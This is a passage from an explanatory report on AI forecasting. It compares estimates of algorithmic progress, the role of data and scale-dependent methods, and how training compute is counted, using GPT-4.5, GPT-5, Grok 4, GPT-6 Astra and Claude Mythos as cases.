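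Here *t* is the number of years since a reference date, *n* and *d* are the rates of improvement, and the other letters are constants. Training compute is proportional to *N* × *D*, so the compute needed for a given error falls by a factor of e^(*n*+*d*) each year. The preferred version of the equation gave a halving time of 8.4 months for the compute needed, or a 2.7× reduction each year. The ten best versions together gave 7.8 months, or 2.9×.

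This equation assumes a multiplier that applies equally to every model of a given year, whatever its size, so fitting it to data can only produce a single yearly factor. Ho and colleagues also tried versions in which the exponents α and β change over time, which would make new methods worth more in larger runs. Those versions fitted almost as well, so the data were not enough to tell whether the multiplier is the same for models of all sizes. Extrapolated over 2014 to 2023, the estimate implies a total gain of about 22,000×, but the data did not show a gain of even 10,000×.

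The equation also assumes that all developers had equally good methods at any given time. The researcher Parker Whitfill pointed out that this can bias the result in either direction. If the developers with the best methods also train the largest models, the fit attributes part of the benefit of those methods to compute, and the true rate of algorithmic progress is higher than estimated. If the best methods are used in small runs, the true rate is lower. In a 2026 essay for Epoch AI, Anson Ho, one of the study's two lead authors, accepted that the objection might be devastating, since the true growth rate could be as much as nine times slower. Whitfill and two colleagues later arrived at the same estimate of 3× a year, with a 95% interval of 2× to 40×.

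A second study, which Ho and colleagues published in 2025, used benchmark scores instead of text prediction and arrived at 6× a year. A rough calculation shows how. The best models gained about 0.55 units a year on the study's capability scale, and a tenfold increase in compute added about 0.39 units in Meta's Llama models. Effective compute therefore grew by

$$10^{0.55/0.39} \approx 26\times \text{ a year}$$

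Dividing by the 4× to 5× growth in actual compute leaves 5× to 6× a year for algorithms. But 0.39 is an average, and the Llama generations ranged from 0.28, which would give about 20×, to 0.46, which would give 3× to 4×. The estimate therefore depends heavily on 12 models from one company.

### Methods that save more in larger runs

A method is scale-dependent if the share of compute it saves changes with the size of the training run. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* sorted methods into compute-dependent and compute-independent ones, partly by noting which appeared only in the largest models. Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT then tested the idea with experiments in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*.

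They started with a small Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, and removed its later improvements one at a time. Most were worth less than 2× in compute. They also compared it with an LSTM, the earlier standard design, which processes text one token after another. All the changes together were worth 7.9×, whereas multiplying the separate gains would have predicted 21.7×. So improvements overlap even at a single scale, and a forecaster who multiplies their gains will overestimate the total.

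Gundlach and colleagues trained both designs at a range of sizes, up to about 20 million parameters for the LSTM and 29 million for the Transformer. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a fairly high error, and 29 times as much to reach a lower error, which takes a larger run. But the modern Transformer's advantage over a Transformer with 2017 components hardly changed with size.

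The other scale-dependent change they identified was a correction to how developers divide compute between parameters and data. An influential 2020 paper had recommended adding parameters much faster than data. In 2022, DeepMind's Chinchilla paper showed that the two should grow in equal proportion. The mistake wasted little compute in small runs and more in large ones.

Extrapolating these results to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, the level that notable models had reached by 2023 on the trend the study used, gives a total of

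$$352 \times 3.7 \times 2.6 \approx 3{,}400$$

where 352 is the gain from the switch to the Transformer, 3.7 the gain from the Chinchilla correction and 2.6 the gain from everything else. Over 11 years this is 2.1× a year. Measured in orders of magnitude, the two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of it.

Ho points out in the Epoch AI essay that none of the LSTM runs exceeded 10^17 FLOP, so the result assumes that a pattern found in tiny models continues over about five more orders of magnitude of compute. The first version of the study gave a total twice as large, though the yearly rate was only slightly higher, at 2.23×. The basic finding is more secure than the numbers, because the experiments themselves showed the Transformer's growing advantage.

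The gain from mixture-of-experts models, in which each token passes through only part of the network, may also grow with compute. Gundlach and colleagues counted it as a constant 2×. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two studies that found larger gains, 7× at 10^22 FLOP in one and 20× at 10^20 FLOP in the other. Their estimates conflict, but in both studies the gain keeps rising with compute.

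### What happens when compute stops growing

Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, uses invented numbers to show why a single multiplier fails when an algorithm's benefit depends on scale. In the example, mixture-of-experts multiplies effective compute by 1.1 in a training run of 10^20 FLOP and by 4 in a run of 10^25 FLOP. A forecaster who applied the gain measured in the small run to the large one would estimate its effective compute at 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, when the correct figure is 4 × 10^25.

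If the gain rises smoothly between those two points, each tenfold increase in compute raises the multiplier by 29%. With training compute growing 5× a year, the multiplier would grow 20% a year even without new algorithms. Someone comparing new models with old ones would count this growth as algorithmic progress.

The same thing happens whenever two methods follow scaling laws with different exponents. If the old method's error falls as *C*^−α and the new method's as *C*^−β, then a run that uses compute *C* with the new method matches an old run with *m*(*C*) times as much, where

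$$m(C) = k\,C^{s}, \qquad s = \frac{\beta}{\alpha} - 1$$

and *k* is a constant. If the exponents are equal, *s* is zero and the multiplier is a fixed number. If the new method has the larger exponent, the multiplier rises with compute. When compute grows by a factor *g* each year and new inventions add a factor *i*, the measured rate of progress is

$$\text{measured algorithmic progress} = i \times g^{s}$$

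If compute stops growing, *g* is 1, the second term disappears and only the new inventions are left.

In Gundlach's results, the second term is large. When compute grows 4.1× a year, mixture-of-experts Transformers become about 63% more efficient relative to LSTMs each year without any change in design, which corresponds to an *s* of about 0.35. Compared with ordinary Transformers, the same models have a constant 2× gain, so the rate of progress is zero. Any yearly rate therefore depends on which older method researchers choose as the reference.

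Forethought uses figures from the first version of the study to estimate how much progress would have been lost without growth in compute. Efficiency rises 21,400-fold by 2025 with the actual growth in compute, and 155-fold with every run held at 10^18 FLOP. Counting from 2017, Forethought gets a doubling every 7 months with compute growth and every 13 months without it. Gundlach spreads the same 155-fold gain over 2012 to 2023 and gets 1.58× a year, or a doubling every 18 months. Most of the gain at fixed compute comes from one event, the switch to the Transformer, so a forecaster who extends either rate assumes that something comparable will happen again.

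Discovery could also slow down, because a method that helps only in large runs looks unremarkable in small ones, and researchers without growing compute might never notice it. Forethought argues that large runs make such discoveries easier, since even a badly built Transformer would easily beat an LSTM at today's scale. But it also suggests that if each new scale brings methods that nobody could have found before, researchers whose compute stopped growing at a very high level might still have many left to find. Past rates of progress would then be a poor guide to what they could achieve.

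### A contest with fixed data and model size

In a 2026 follow-up, Gundlach avoided the long extrapolation by studying a public contest, the NanoGPT speedrun. Contestants compete to train a small language model to a fixed error on a fixed set of text in the least time, using the same eight chips. The main contest limits the model to about 124 million active parameters, the size of the smallest GPT-2. Every record comes with its code and training history, so outsiders can see which changes produced which gains.

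Gundlach estimated the FLOP used for each record and found that almost all the time saved since 2024 came from using fewer operations. Running the same operations faster contributed a speedup of only about 1.1×. Compute efficiency had risen about 30-fold since GPT-2's original training in 2019, or 1.6× a year.

This is nearly the same as the 1.58× that the earlier experiments imply for runs of 10^18 FLOP, but Gundlach found the match suspiciously close. Over 2019 to 2023, where the two analyses overlap, the experiments imply a total gain of 2.85× and the speedrun implies 6.8×. Some of the contestants' tricks may only work for runs of that size, and Gundlach thinks the earlier study probably missed some real improvements. The contest also excludes, by design, progress from better training data and larger models. Gundlach roughly estimates that including better data and better use of it raises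 the total to about 300×, or 2.2× a year.

### How much of the progress is better data

Beren Millidge, who has worked on training language models, argued in 2025 that forecasters should divide progress into compute, algorithms and data, and that much of what they call algorithmic progress belongs under data. Millidge's main example is Qwen3, a Chinese model from 2025 that has almost the same design and training method as Meta's Llama 2 from 2023 but performs far better. Llama 2 learned mostly from ordinary web pages, while Qwen3's developers added large amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and question-answering, similar to the tasks used to test models. As indirect evidence, Millidge estimated that the two largest sellers of training data each have yearly revenue of about $1 billion, most of it apparently from AI laboratories.

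Millidge proposed a direct test, training old and new designs on old and new data with the same compute. Patel and Han (2026) ran a version of this test in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. They took a public model design and a public text collection for each stage between 2019 and 2025, trained the combinations with up to 10^19 FLOP, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Newer data was equivalent to using 12.0× as much compute, and newer designs to using 3.7× as much.

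The newest design trained on the newest data gained 1.57× a year over the oldest pair, or about 15× over six years. Multiplying the separate gains from design and data would give 44×, so the two improvements overlap a good deal when measured in compute, much as the separate Transformer improvements did.

Patel and Han warn that their small models may exaggerate the value of carefully selecting training text. Poor text wastes much of a small model's limited capacity, whereas a large model can absorb almost everything. Strict filtering also leaves less text, which a large run would have to repeat many times. Forethought mentions research suggesting that with enough compute it is best not to filter at all. For this kind of improvement, *s* would be negative, and a multiplier measured in small runs would be too high for the frontier instead of too low.

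The choice of benchmark matters too. Patel and Han found that the Pile did worse than older text selected from links on Reddit, even though it included scientific papers, legal opinions and code. The benchmarks consist mostly of multiple-choice questions in ordinary English, and patents and program code help little with those. A coding test might well have reversed the order. Better data doesn't act like a general increase in compute, because it improves some abilities much more than others.

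In the Epoch AI essay, Ho accepts much of Millidge's argument. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 appeared almost six years apart, so progress of 10× a year would mean a millionfold gain in efficiency, and Ho doubts that differences in their design could explain that. But data may not explain the rest of the gain either. Some studies still found very fast progress after trying to exclude models that learned from larger ones or from synthetic text.

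Unlike scale dependence, data can explain Ho's observation that models had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. The later disclosure that most of Anthropic's 2026 models took less than 10^26 FLOP each strengthens the point. If the measured gains came mainly from larger final runs, those models should have improved much less than they did. But this doesn't show that progress would survive a halt in all compute, since developers use so much of their compute for work other than the final run.

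### Improvements that do not accumulate

In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Steven Byrnes (2026) doubts that the usual estimates describe a steady stream of better algorithms. He estimates that improvements to the core learning method, apart from the Transformer itself and sensible settings for it, have probably added less than 10× since 2018, or about 30% a year. He thinks the 8-month halving time is mostly a product of how Ho and colleagues measured it, because their method counts the growing advantage of a one-time switch as new progress in later years.

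Other improvements are real but limited, so they can't produce another factor of ten every two years indefinitely. Engineers can use more of a chip's capacity, up to 100%, and store numbers with fewer bits, down to one. Such work may reduce the compute needed by a factor of 20 when the first version of a program is crude, but by much less afterwards.

Counting algorithmic progress as extra compute can also lead forecasters to count the same gain twice. In one of Byrnes's examples, a company runs its chips at 60% of their peak speed. It buys more chips, and the difficulty of connecting them lowers this to 40%, until its engineers bring it back to 60%. The company could record the recovery as a 1.5× algorithmic gain, but a forecaster who counts the extra chips at 60% has already included it. Byrnes suspects that something like this lies behind the rate of about 4× a year that Dario Amodei,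 Anthropic's chief executive, suggested in 2025. Over seven years, that rate would multiply to a gain in the thousands, far more than Byrnes can find in the known improvements. However, Amodei also said that progress had sped up, so the rate may have been lower before.

As a check, Byrnes looked at nanochat, a small open project that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Training it costs about $73, compared with roughly $43,000 for GPT-2 in 2019. Byrnes suggests that the 600-fold saving could come from 6× cheaper hardware, 5× better learning methods, 2.5× better engineering and 8× better data. He chose these factors to show that his account could fit the total, and did not measure them. The total excluding hardware is more certain, at about 100× in seven years, or 1.9× a year.

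### Catching up with a known capability

The highest estimates measure a different quantity, how quickly the compute needed to match an existing model falls. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Scher, 2025), an analysis for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, combined Epoch AI's compute estimates with an index that averages ten benchmarks. For each of a range of index scores, Scher fitted a trend line to the models from 2023 to 2025 that reached the score with less training compute than any earlier model that had reached it. In the median trend, the compute needed fell 16× a year. An average weighted by Scher's judgement of how informative each score was gave about 60×.

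The lines range from 2× a year for one score to 30,000× for another because many of them are based on only a few models. Ho gives an extreme example of this problem. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute. If that rate continued for a year, the gain would be 5^12, or more than 200 million-fold.

The evidence that catching up is fast is stronger than the evidence for any particular rate. Scher compared two Alibaba models released seven and a half months apart. The newer one did better with about a tenth of the compute, which corresponds to a reduction of roughly 40× a year. A critic who considered the method unreliable still expected the compute needed for one score to fall 13-fold over the following year, not far from Scher's prediction of 20-fold.

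Catching up is easier than leading, partly because of distillation. As Ho notes, distillation lets a developer match a larger model with less compute, but doesn't let the developer surpass that model with the same compute. Newer models have also had more training on the kinds of tasks in the index, and many are reasoning models, which shift part of the compute from training to use. A catch-up rate is useful for predicting how soon a second company will have a given capability, but using it to predict when the first company will build AGI would give a date that is much too early.

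### How companies measure their own progress

Davidson accepts that scale dependence inflates estimates of algorithmic progress but thinks the effect is small in AI companies' internal figures. He is concerned with the software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems would improve their own algorithms faster and faster while the supply of chips stayed almost constant. Without growth in compute, only the part of progress that comes from new inventions would count.

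Davidson guesses that companies compare each new model with the scaling curve of the previous year's methods. Suppose a company trains a model with 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10^25 FLOP in 2026. If the 2025 methods would have needed 10^26 FLOP to match the second model, the company would report a gain of 3.3×. To remove the effect of scale, it should train a model with its 2026 methods on the 2025 budget of 10^25 FLOP. If the 2025 methods would need 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP to match that model, the gain at constant compute is 2.5×.

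The difference is small because only one year's growth in compute separates the two models. A company that updates its reference every year also stops crediting an old invention with new gains, since the next year's reference already includes that invention. Gundlach's comparison with the LSTM, by contrast, covers more than a decade of growth.

As Davidson says, all the numbers in this argument are invented, and nobody outside the companies knows how they do the calculation. Even a small difference in the yearly rate adds up. After five years without growth in compute, a rate of 3.3× a year would give a gain of about 400×, and 2.5× a year would give about 100×. The slower rate would take another year and a half to reach 400×. Davidson asks companies to publish results for their new methods at the previous year's scale, which would replace these guesses with data.

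### A forecast without a single multiplier

| Estimate | What it compares | Yearly gain |
|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | Old and new designs and data in small runs, on easy benchmarks | 1.57× |
| Gundlach's follow-up | Training of one small model on fixed data | 1.6× |
| *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* | Designs from 2012 to 2023, extrapolated to larger runs | 2.1× |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Text prediction by published models | About 3× |
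| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Benchmark scores, after removing the effect of compute | 6× |
| Scher | The least compute that matches a known score | 16× to 60× |

Ho's own best guess in 2026 for algorithmic progress is 10× a year, with an 80% interval of 2× to 50×. This covers all of training, including the later stages that most of these studies cover badly. One reason to go above the older figures is the gain from reasoning methods. Ho admits the guess might be different on another day.

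As long as compute keeps growing at its usual pace, this disagreement has only a modest effect on forecast dates. In the earlier worked example, with a threshold of 10^30 FLOP and compute growing 5× a year, algorithmic progress of 1.6× a year gives a date in early 2029, 3× gives spring 2028, and 10× gives mid-2027. The forecaster also doesn't need to know how much of the progress depends on scale, because the same growth in compute would keep producing the same gains.

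If the largest run stayed at Grok 4's 5 × 10^26 FLOP instead, the three rates would give dates of late 2041, mid-2032 and late 2028. The date would then depend almost entirely on the rate, and whichever rate the forecaster had measured, part of it would disappear once compute stopped growing. A forecast with slower compute growth but algorithmic progress still at 3× a year is therefore too early, unless the 3× came from better data or from inventions that work equally well at any scale.

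Scale dependence can also make a forecast too late. Cotra stated her thresholds in terms of 2020 methods, at scales where nobody has used them. If newer methods have an *s* of only 0.1, a multiplier measured in runs of 10^25 FLOP would be four times as large at 10^31. The run that meets the threshold would be smaller than a constant multiplier implies, and it would come sooner.

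## GPT-5 beats a model trained with more compute

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and GPT-5 in August. GPT-5 was clearly the stronger model, although its final training run was probably several times smaller, so ranking the two by training compute would put them in the wrong order. Each earlier generation of GPT had used roughly 100 times as much training compute as the one before, and another increase of that size would have taken GPT-5 to about 10^27 FLOP.

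### The size of the two runs

Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 was trained with about 5 × 10^25 FLOP. Ho says it used about a fifth as much compute as Grok 4, which implies 10^26 FLOP, so the estimate is uncertain by at least a factor of two.

GPT-4.5 is harder to pin down. Epoch AI lists it at 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, barely more than GPT-5, but that figure appears among those inferred from benchmark scores, so it can't serve as a test here. When Epoch AI estimated the cost of the run, it used evidence about the hardware instead, and arrived at 40,000 to 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips running for 90 to 165 days. Taking 60,000 chips, 120 days and 40% of the chip's peak speed gives

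$$60{,}000 \times (1.04 \times 10^{7}\ \text{s}) \times (4 \times 10^{14}\ \text{FLOP/s}) \approx 2.5 \times 10^{26}\ \text{FLOP}$$

or five times the estimate for GPT-5. The extremes of the two ranges give 1.2 × 10^26 and 5.7 × 10^26, so GPT-4.5's run was larger even at the low end.

GPT-4.5 improved on GPT-4 about as much as its size would suggest, though many people found it disappointing. Epoch AI scores it at 137.6 on the ECI, 11 points above GPT-4, and it used about 12 times the compute. In Meta's Llama models, a tenfold increase in compute raised scores by roughly 9 points when converted to the same scale. At that rate, compute alone would account for almost all of GPT-4.5's gain, even though algorithms had also improved for two years. The returns to pre-training may therefore have weakened somewhat, as Greenblatt suspected in 2025.

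Competition was the bigger problem for GPT-4.5. Anthropic had released Claude 3.7 Sonnet three days earlier. It scored 141.8, and comments from the company suggest it cost only a few tens of millions of dollars to train. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, believes OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than a Claude model older than 3.7 Sonnet, according to *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article on the AI news site Transformer.

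### How reasoning methods saved pre-training

Pre-training teaches a model to predict text. Reinforcement learning then turns it into a reasoning model. The model writes many attempts at a problem, and a program checks which ones end in the right answer. Training makes the steps in successful attempts more likely. After many rounds, the model has learned to work at length, try different approaches and correct its mistakes.

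Until these methods appeared in September 2024, most developers spent about 100 times as much compute on pre-training as on post-training. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that the new methods let a developer cut pre-training roughly tenfold and still get the same performance. It illustrates the saving with round numbers:

| | Pre-training | Post-training | Total |
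|---|---|---|---|
| Older methods | $200 million | $2 million | $202 million |
| Reasoning methods | $20 million | $2 million | $22 million |

Both rows have the same post-training budget, but the second developer spends it on a much better method, and the total falls by a factor of about nine. The budgets are hypothetical. Epoch AI thinks GPT-4.5 actually cost slightly less than Grok 4's roughly $500 million. It also warns that the tenfold saving is estimated from limited data and varies with the benchmark.

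The example shows how a smaller run could match GPT-4.5, but GPT-5 scored 12 points higher. Epoch AI attributes this to OpenAI scaling up post-training on a smaller model as far as it could in the time available.

OpenAI could in principle have applied the same methods to GPT-4.5. But reinforcement learning requires running the model repeatedly on practice tasks, which is slow and expensive with a large model, and developers need many trial runs to get it working. Suitable tasks also take time to design. OpenAI was under pressure to release something soon, because Anthropic's models were ahead in coding and people had been expecting a GPT-5 since late 2023. A smaller model is also cheaper to run, though Epoch AI doubts this mattered much, since OpenAI could have distilled a large model into a small one.

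### Grok 4 and Llama 4 Behemoth

Two other 2025 models used a lot of compute without taking a clear lead. One was xAI's Grok 4, which came out a month before GPT-5 and used about ten times as much training compute. It scored 146.9 on the ECI, level with OpenAI's o3 from April and three points below GPT-5. Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Transformer that xAI had more or less tried to force a result with money, which is easier to get than good algorithms.

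Most of the compute xAI added for Grok 4 went to post-training, although the model is usually cited as evidence against scaling pre-training. Epoch AI assumes that Grok 4 had the same pre-training as Grok 3, followed by reinforcement learning that used 10% to 100% as much compute as the pre-training. The upper figure comes from a slide xAI showed at the launch. If that figure is right, xAI used far more compute on reinforcement learning than OpenAI could have used for GPT-5, and still got a weaker model. In that case, a forecast based on post-training compute instead of pre-training compute would also have ranked these models incorrectly.

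The evidence from Llama 4 Behemoth is weaker. Meta announced the model in April 2025 while it was still in training, and Epoch AI's preliminary estimate of its compute is 5.2 × 10^25 FLOP, about the same as GPT-5. Epoch AI says Behemoth used more than three times GPT-4's compute without clearly beating the best competitors, though the ratio is 2.5 according to its own figures. Behemoth has no ECI score, so the comparison depends on benchmark results available before training finished.

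The models trained with the most compute were no longer the ones with the best scores. In the two and a half years after GPT-4's release, most of the best models used less than three times its training compute. At 5× growth a year, the trend for the largest runs, training compute would have grown 56-fold over that period.

### What reinforcement learning and longer reasoning bring

Comparing models that share a pre-trained base gives a rough idea of what the later training stages add. OpenAI has not confirmed which model o1 started from, but Epoch AI presumes it was GPT-4o.

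| Comparison | ECI scores | Gain | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (November 2024) and o1 | 129.4 → 142.7 | 13.3 | Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning |
| DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 | 133.1 → 139.7 | 6.6 | Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning |
| Grok 3 and Grok 4 | 139.1 → 146.9 | 7.8 | Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning |
| GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro | 150.0 → 150.3 | 0.3 | Mainly more computation per answer |
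| GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.2 Pro | 153.3 → 155.1 | 1.8 | Mainly more computation per answer |
| GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.5 Pro | 158.7 → 161.7 | 3.0 | Mainly more computation per answer |

Epoch AI assumes that post-training added between 1% and 30% to the base model's compute for o1 and related models. The Llama models gained 9 points for each tenfold increase in pre-training compute. At that rate, a gain of 13 points would have taken about 30 times as much pre-training compute. Grok 4's gain would have taken about seven times as much, but its total compute at most doubled.

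The first three comparisons can't separate the effects of reinforcement learning and longer reasoning, because a model has to learn to reason at length before the extra length helps. The Pro versions come closer to isolating the effect of computation at the time of use. Their advantage has grown from almost nothing in 2025 to three points in April 2026, but it is still small, and the uncertainty ranges of each pair overlap where Epoch AI gives them. Later models may be better at using extra computation.

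Nobody outside the companies knows the best way to divide compute between pre-training and reinforcement learning. A reader of Greenblatt's post pointed out in August 2025 that there seemed to be no published research on the question, and thought a ratio of 1 to 10 was as conceivable as one of 40 to 1. Greenblatt thought that reinforcement learning on a fixed base model might bring diminishing returns, but that developers had not been scaling it up for long enough to tell.

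### Which compute to count

A forecast based on training compute needs a rule for what belongs in the total. One could count everything that contributes to a model's answers:

$$C_{\text{total}} = C_{\text{pre}} + C_{\text{post}} + C_{\text{experiments}} + C_{\text{teacher}} + n\,c$$

where *n* is the number of answers the model gives and *c* is the computation per answer. The usual definition keeps only the first two terms, which make up the final training run. For most models before 2024 this hardly affected comparisons, because developers divided their compute in similar ways. For GPT-4.5 and GPT-5, it decides which model comes out larger.

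| What is counted | GPT-4.5 | GPT-5 | Larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final training run | About 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP | About 5 × 10^25 FLOP | GPT-4.5 |
| OpenAI's research and training compute in the main year of development | $5 billion (2024) | $9 billion (2025, projected) | GPT-5 |
| Final run plus a teacher the size of GPT-4.5 (hypothetical) | About 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP | About 3 × 10^26 FLOP | GPT-5 |
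| Computation per answer | Larger model, short answers | Smaller model, long reasoning | Depends on the question |

Experiments take up most of OpenAI's budget for research and training compute. At $2 per chip-hour, the run estimated above for GPT-4.5 would have cost about $350 million, or 7% of that budget in 2024. Epoch AI therefore thinks that developing GPT-5 probably took more compute in total than developing GPT-4.5, even though the final run was smaller. The annual figures are only a rough guide because they come partly from projections shown to investors and also cover spending on other models.

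GPT-5's training compute depends on whether the total includes the compute used by any larger model that helped teach it, as in distillation. A count of the final run alone leaves that compute out. Meta used Behemoth to teach the smaller Llama 4 models, but whether GPT-5 had such a teacher is not public. If GPT-4.5 was its teacher and all of the teacher's compute counts, GPT-5's total must be larger than GPT-4.5's. However, counting all of it toward one model seems excessive when several models learn from the same teacher.

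Computation at the time of use differs from the other terms because the user can change it after training. A model performs about two FLOP per active parameter for each token it writes. If GPT-5 had a tenth of GPT-4.5's active parameters and wrote 20 times as many tokens to solve a problem, it would use twice as much computation as GPT-4.5 on that problem, but far less on a question it answered at once. The same trained model can therefore have several levels of capability, depending on how much computation it uses. A forecaster has to specify how much computation the first AGI may use per task, a quantity that neither Cannell nor Cotra needed to vary in their thresholds.

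Reinforcement learning makes up a smaller share of a training run when compute is measured in FLOP than when it is measured in chip time, because it involves generating a lot of text, which uses a chip's arithmetic less efficiently than pre-training does. Greenblatt's reader estimates that a developer who gave both stages equal chip time would perform about four times as many FLOP in pre-training. Reinforcement learning would then account for half of the chip time but only a fifth of the FLOP.

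The same problem affects forecasts of companies' capacity to run AI. According to Epoch AI's research listing, *Our latest work*, the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while the chips' total computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. How fast a chip can run a model also depends on its memory and its connections to other chips, which a count of operations doesn't measure.

### A steeper capability trend

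Since the first reasoning models in September 2024, the best ECI score has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. Epoch AI calculated these rates in September 2026 by fitting a line to the models in each group that set a record for that group when they came out. The line for models without reasoning runs from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5.

GPT-4.5 was two points above that line, but six points below the line for reasoning models on the same date. If the older line had continued, it would have reached GPT-5's score around June 2027, nearly two years after GPT-5 came out, and the 162.5 that Claude Fable 5 scored in June 2026 only in spring 2029. A forecast based on the older trend would have predicted these scores too late, and its error would have grown by about eight points a year.

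A forecaster who plots capability against pre-training compute has a different problem. A line from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 rises by about 11 points for each tenfold increase in compute, which is plausible, but a line from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5 slopes downwards. Fitting a single line through all three mixes the effect of compute with the effect of a new method, so its slope depends mostly on which models are in the sample.

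Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested eight kinds of curve on four measures of capability, judging each curve by how well it predicted later data. On three measures (the ECI, METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics tests), separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models predicted best. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. On the fourth, a set of unusual machine-learning problems called WeirdML, a single straight line predicted best.

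WeirdML gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and developers have not trained models for conditions like these. The measures on which progress accelerated consist largely of programming and mathematics problems, where a program can check the answers. Epoch AI cautions that progress on other kinds of work may not have accelerated as much. WeirdML also had only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so a change could have gone undetected.

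An earlier analysis by Epoch AI dates the acceleration to April 2024, with a 90% interval that ends in August, before any reasoning model was available. This doesn't rule out reasoning models as the cause, because the analysis required the lines fitted before and after the acceleration to meet, so it couldn't represent a sudden jump. In the newer analysis, the lines are nearly five points apart in September 2024, and the steeper line, extended backwards, meets the other in February. If there was a jump in September, requiring the lines to meet would therefore place the break several months too early.

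The size of the acceleration is less certain than its timing. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* argues that the distances between ECI scores depend on the assumptions behind the scale, much as with IQ. It also says that the ECI and time horizons may share a measurement error, in which case their agreement would be weak evidence. This is a good reason not to treat 14 and 6 as exact rates, but it doesn't change GPT-5's ranking above GPT-4.5.

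It is also unclear from the scores which part of the change mattered most, because developers increased reinforcement learning, let models write out their reasoning and used more computation on each answer, all within a few months. The faster trend depends on a supply of suitable practice tasks if reinforcement learning was responsible, and on how much customers will pay for each answer if the cause was mostly the extra computation per answer.

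### A broken trend or a pause

Before GPT-5, OpenAI built a much larger model, found it uncompetitive and went back to a smaller one. One could conclude that the link between training compute and capability had broken. If so, the next gains would come from better methods, and forecasts based on training compute would lose most of their value.

Epoch AI argued in September 2025 that the trend had only paused, because post-training had started from such a low base. If post-training takes a fraction *r* as much compute as pre-training, tripling it increases the total by

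$$\frac{2r}{1+r}$$

When *r* is 1%, tripling post-training compute adds 2% to total training compute, and by Epoch AI's estimate it helps at least as much as tripling pre-training compute. When *r* is 10%, it adds 18%, and when the two stages use equal compute, it doubles the total. According to one estimate that Epoch AI cites, developers were increasing post-training compute tenfold every four months, which would take *r* from 1% to 100% in eight months. After that, developers can keep scaling post-training only by making the whole run larger. Epoch AI expected this to happen within little more than a year, though it said a shortage of text or practice tasks might interfere.

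A chip shortage also contributed to the pause. You estimated that OpenAI had about 500,000 chips at the start of 2025 and would have needed at least 200,000, probably more, for a run of 10^27 FLOP. That would have occupied around half its chips for three months, when it also needed them to serve customers and run experiments. Transformer's article relies heavily on Epoch AI's work, and its author had helped to edit the piece on GPT-5, so it should not count as independent support.

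The shortage eased quickly. Lee (2025), in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that a single Microsoft site in Atlanta could perform about 70 training runs the size of GPT-4's, totaling about 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP, in the time GPT-4's training took.

In *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, tmychow argues that reasoning models may give developers a new reason to enlarge pre-training. A model that writes thousands of words for each answer is expensive to run. A larger model that knows more may reach the answer in fewer words and cost less overall. The saving depends on how much shorter its answers are, since each word costs more to produce.

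### Whether GPT-6 used more compute

Epoch AI predicted that GPT-6 would probably take more training compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and said it came from the company's largest-ever training run, on more than 100,000 chips at its Stargate site in Texas, as Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, called it the company's first run on more than 100,000 chips, according to PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest*. The chips were also newer and faster than those used to train GPT-4.5. The prediction therefore almost certainly came true, although OpenAI has not published the run's training compute in FLOP.

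On present evidence, OpenAI's final training runs are growing again but have not caught up with the earlier trend. If 100,000 of these chips ran for 90 days at 40% of a peak speed of 2.5 × 10^15 FLOP per second, Astra's run used about 8 × 10^26 FLOP, three times the estimate for GPT-4.5. Growth of 5× a year between the two releases would have required 11 times the GPT-4.5 estimate, which would have taken those chips about eleven months. The gap would be smaller if the run was longer or used considerably more chips.

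The split between pre-training and reinforcement learning is also unknown. OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, credits large investments in both. If reinforcement learning took half of the run, Astra's pre-training would be only about 1.6 times the whole of GPT-4.5's. OpenAI also gave other models a significant role in supervising Astra's training, and the compute they used may not be part of the final run. Anthropic's larger 2026 models are a second test of whether pre-training is growing again.

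## Claude Mythos and the return to larger training runs

The models of 2025 did not settle whether a much larger training run would still produce a clearly better model. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, announced on 7 April 2026, is the closest thing to a test of this. Outsiders think Anthropic used far more compute for it than for earlier Claude models, and it scored well above the company's earlier trend. Scale may explain most of that jump, but it does not explain why Anthropic's models improved so quickly later in the year.

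### How large the run was

Anthropic has not published Mythos Preview's training compute, so the evidence that it was a larger run is all indirect. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model describes its training data and the stages of training but gives no figures for FLOP, parameters or tokens.

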